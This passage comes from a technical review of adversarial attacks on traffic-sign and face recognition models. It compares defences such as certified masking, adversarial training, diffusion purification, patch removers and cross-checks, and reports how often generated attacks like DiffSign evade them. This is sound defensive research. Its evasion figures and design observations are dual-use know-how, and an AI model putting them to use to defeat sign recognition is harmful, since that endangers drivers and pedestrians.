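Physical attacks often cover more than a few per cent of the image. The 2016 spectacle frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, but because they are long and thin, a mask would have to be much larger to cover them than to cover a compact square of the same area, and it would also hide the eyes. Make-up can cover the whole face and a poster can replace a whole sign, so masking either would leave little to recognise. The guarantee also applies only to classifiers, which choose one label for a cropped picture. A sign detector or a face matcher would need a separate guarantee.

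More masks can extend the guarantee to several patches, but the classifier must then be right under every combination of 2K masks for K patches. With 36 masks, going from one patch to two raises the number of combinations from 666 to 82,251. In a test of 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Allowing for any rectangle that covers 1% of the picture, instead of only a square, lowered the certified rate from 68.2% to 49.8%.

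The defender also has to guess the patch size. Overestimating it gradually lowers certified accuracy, and underestimating it voids the guarantee. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification but leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

Certified accuracy also gives no guarantee about the particular sign in front of a car, because the check needs a clean picture and its correct label, and the car has neither. *MRCert* (2026) explains that certifying an already patched picture is harder because the check has to consider every picture that differs from it by one patch, and some of those differ from the clean original by two patches.

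### Removing patterns that look unnatural

Adversarial training takes the opposite approach and hardens the model itself. During training, the program repeatedly looks for changes that fool the current model and then teaches the model the right answer for them. In symbols, it minimises

E[max L(f(x + δ), y)],

where E averages over the training pictures x with their correct labels y, L is the error of model f, and the maximum is over all changes δ that the designer allows. The model learns to resist that kind of change, and there is no guarantee for any other.

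Within those limits, the training can work well against patches, as their 5.1% success rate against Hingun and colleagues' hardened sign detector suggests. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, as it did for one of the hardened face models that Yang and colleagues tested.

Diffusion-based purification leaves the model alone and cleans the picture first. The software mixes the picture x with random noise ε,

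√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The hope is that the noise drowns the adversarial pattern and the diffusion model fills the gap with something natural.

If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.9, the noise has a typical size of 0.32. A digital change of 10 levels out of 255 is about 0.08 on this scale, so the noise hides it. A patch that alternates between black and white has a contrast of about 1.9 after mixing, six times the noise, so its outline would survive. Much stronger noise could hide the patch, but it would also blur the number on a road sign or the details that identify a face. This suggests that purification works better against faint digital changes than against visible patches, whichever class of attack produced them.

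### Do generated patterns survive?

Generated patterns may survive these defences for two reasons. A defence that removes whatever looks unnatural is less likely to remove the output of a model trained to make natural-looking pictures. Adversarial training on noisy pixel patterns may also fail to prepare a model for a picture of a panda on a stop sign. Both are plausible inferences, but what counts as natural can differ between a person, a patch detector and a diffusion model.

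The best evidence comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which introduced DiffSign. The paper tests three defences that find and remove patches before the image reaches the sign detector.

| Patch remover | How it finds patches | DiffSign's success |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | A separate detector trained to find patches | 83% |
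| SAC | Marks suspicious areas and masks them | 58% |
| NutNet | Looks for areas that a generative model finds unusual | 44% |

NAPGuard left 97% of genuine signs detectable but seems to have had little effect on DiffSign, since the attack averaged 82.7% on eight undefended detectors. NutNet worked better against DiffSign but cut detection of genuine signs to 4%. The recogniser then reported DiffSign's false signs 11 times as often as real ones, so NutNet would be useless in a car.

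The team also tried simple ways of cleaning the image, such as compression, blurring, adding noise and reducing the number of colour levels. At high strength, all except the last weakened the attack somewhat, but none stopped it completely. These tests used digital images and a single detector, YOLOv5.

The paper attributes DiffSign's survival to its natural appearance. The tests support this explanation for patch removers, but they don't compare DiffSign with a pixel attack under the same defences, so it isn't clear how much the generator contributed. They also don't include adversarial training or diffusion-based purification, so any claim that DiffSign would survive either is an inference.

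ContraNet, a defence that checks whether a picture's appearance fits the label the model gave it, was more successful. It caught DiffSign's designs without text but missed those with text. DiffSign suggests, but does not test, making sign recognisers pay more attention to text. An attacker who added readable text to fool the recogniser would then make the false sign more obvious to people, who also rely heavily on the word to recognise a stop sign.

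The face results from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with the argument. Kim and colleagues submit a complete synthetic face, so a defence has no patch to find or added noise to remove. Ahmadieh and Karimian's diffusion attack mainly changes broad facial structure, which should be harder to remove by purification than fine texture. These observations don't measure how many faces would still match after purification.

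Kim and colleagues cite a recent diffusion-based face attack that includes a method for weakening purification, which suggests that a natural appearance alone may not be enough for generated faces to survive that defence.

### Checking the picture against other evidence

Cross-checks compare the model's answer with earlier frames, other sensors or a map. They test whether the answer fits the rest of the scene, so they should work equally well against all three classes. Their success depends more on whether the attacker wants to hide an object or make one appear.

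Suppose an attack hides a stop sign from the camera in 90% of approaches, and a map lists 95% of real stop signs. If the car stops when either the camera detects a sign or the map lists one, it misses the sign in only 4.5% of approaches (0.9 × 0.05). But it also stops for any false sign the camera detects and for signs that have been removed but are still on the map. If the car stops only when the camera detects a sign that the map also lists, it rejects most false signs. But even without an attack, it ignores the 5% of real signs missing from the map, which would include temporary signs at roadworks.

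Sensors have similar limits. LiDAR can measure a flat panel beside the road, so it could trigger an alarm when the camera stops detecting anything there. It can't interpret what a poster shows, though, and DiffSign's posters were about the size of a real sign. At a door, a depth sensor can distinguish a flat photograph from a head, but printed spectacle frames on a live face have the right shape. These are inferences from what each sensor measures. In the simulator used by Romano Martinez and colleagues, a second camera to the side did let the car stop before an altered sign.

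The evidence on evasion is strongest for defences that check detections over time. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulator, ordinary tracking defeated the older hiding attacks on stop signs but mostly failed against the two that they redesigned around the car's braking distance. A false sign passes a check over time if the detector keeps reporting it. In a physical comparison on YOLOv3, the detector recognised DiffSign's posters from up to 30 metres away, but those made by SIB, a pixel attack, from only about 15. DiffSign's posters therefore give a tracker more consistent detections, although the test doesn't show whether the generator is responsible.

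A check over time can raise false alarms when the detector makes ordinary mistakes. If misses are independent and the detector misses a genuine sign in 5% of frames, six misses in a row are extremely rare. If it misses the sign in half of them, as YOLO v2 did in one test, the chance that any given six frames are all misses rises to about 1.5%. A passing lorry can also cause a false alarm by hiding the sign for more than six frames.

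Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If someone has altered one sign in 100,000, and a check catches 90% of altered signs but wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine ones, it will raise more than 500 false alarms for each real one. A car can't brake hard for every alarm, but it could slow down, ask the driver or run a check that needs more computation. The faster mode of *AdROD*, for example, starts its extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

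### The three classes against each defence

The last column of the table shows what a generator adds, regardless of the attacker's source of information. A generative attack that queries the target also faces the defences in the query column.

| Defence | Query | Transfer | What a generator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful detection | Measured: caught in digital tests. Inferred: fixed batches mostly evade it | Inferred: evades it | Inferred: nothing by itself |
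| Rate limits and lockouts | Inferred: stop long searches, but not small fixed batches | Inferred: evades them | Inferred: helps if it shortens the search |
| Altered scores | Measured: weaken score-based attacks. Inferred: label-only attacks evade them | Inferred: evades them | Inferred: nothing by itself |
| Certified masking, one small patch | Proved: fails on certified pictures | Proved: fails on certified pictures | Proved: nothing |
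| Certified masking, larger or scattered changes | Measured: GRAPHITE evades PatchGuard | Inferred: evades it | Inferred: nothing by itself |
| Patch removal | Inferred: works best on unnatural patterns | Inferred: works best on unnatural patterns | Measured: DiffSign often survives. Inferred: the generator helps |
| Adversarial training | Measured: weakens the attack | Inferred: weakens it if the training covered similar changes | Inferred: may help if the training covered only pixel patterns |
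| Purification | Inferred: removes faint noise better than patches | Inferred: removes faint noise better than patches | Inferred: may help |
| Cross-checks | Inferred: the goal matters more than the method | Inferred: the goal matters more than the method | Measured: DiffSign is recognised from further away than SIB |

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the measured entries in the table come from attacks designed without the defence in mind. A real attacker may know which defence a product uses, or guess it from published work, and design around it. Tests with older attacks then measure only how well the defence handles attackers who don't know about it. In the stop-sign attacks that Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned, for example, the car stayed the same and only the factors the attack took into account changed.

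Testing against informed attackers also shows designers which parts of a defence matter. When Li and colleagues switched off the secret random values in Blacklight's first step, attackers who had worked out its other settings succeeded in up to 25% of cases. With the secret values on, no attack succeeded, even when the researchers gave the attackers those settings. Later attackers still found weaknesses in Blacklight. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that only a properly adaptive attacker can reliably measure the trade-off between a stateful defence's robustness and its accuracy on clean inputs.

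Certified defences avoid much of this problem because their proofs cover every attack within stated limits. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, the better classifier was right on 85.7% of pictures with an adversarial patch, but they had designed the patches against the classifier without its masks. The proof guarantees only 60.0%. Accuracy on those pictures under the worst possible patch of that size lies between the two figures, and an attack designed against the classifier with its masks would help to show where.
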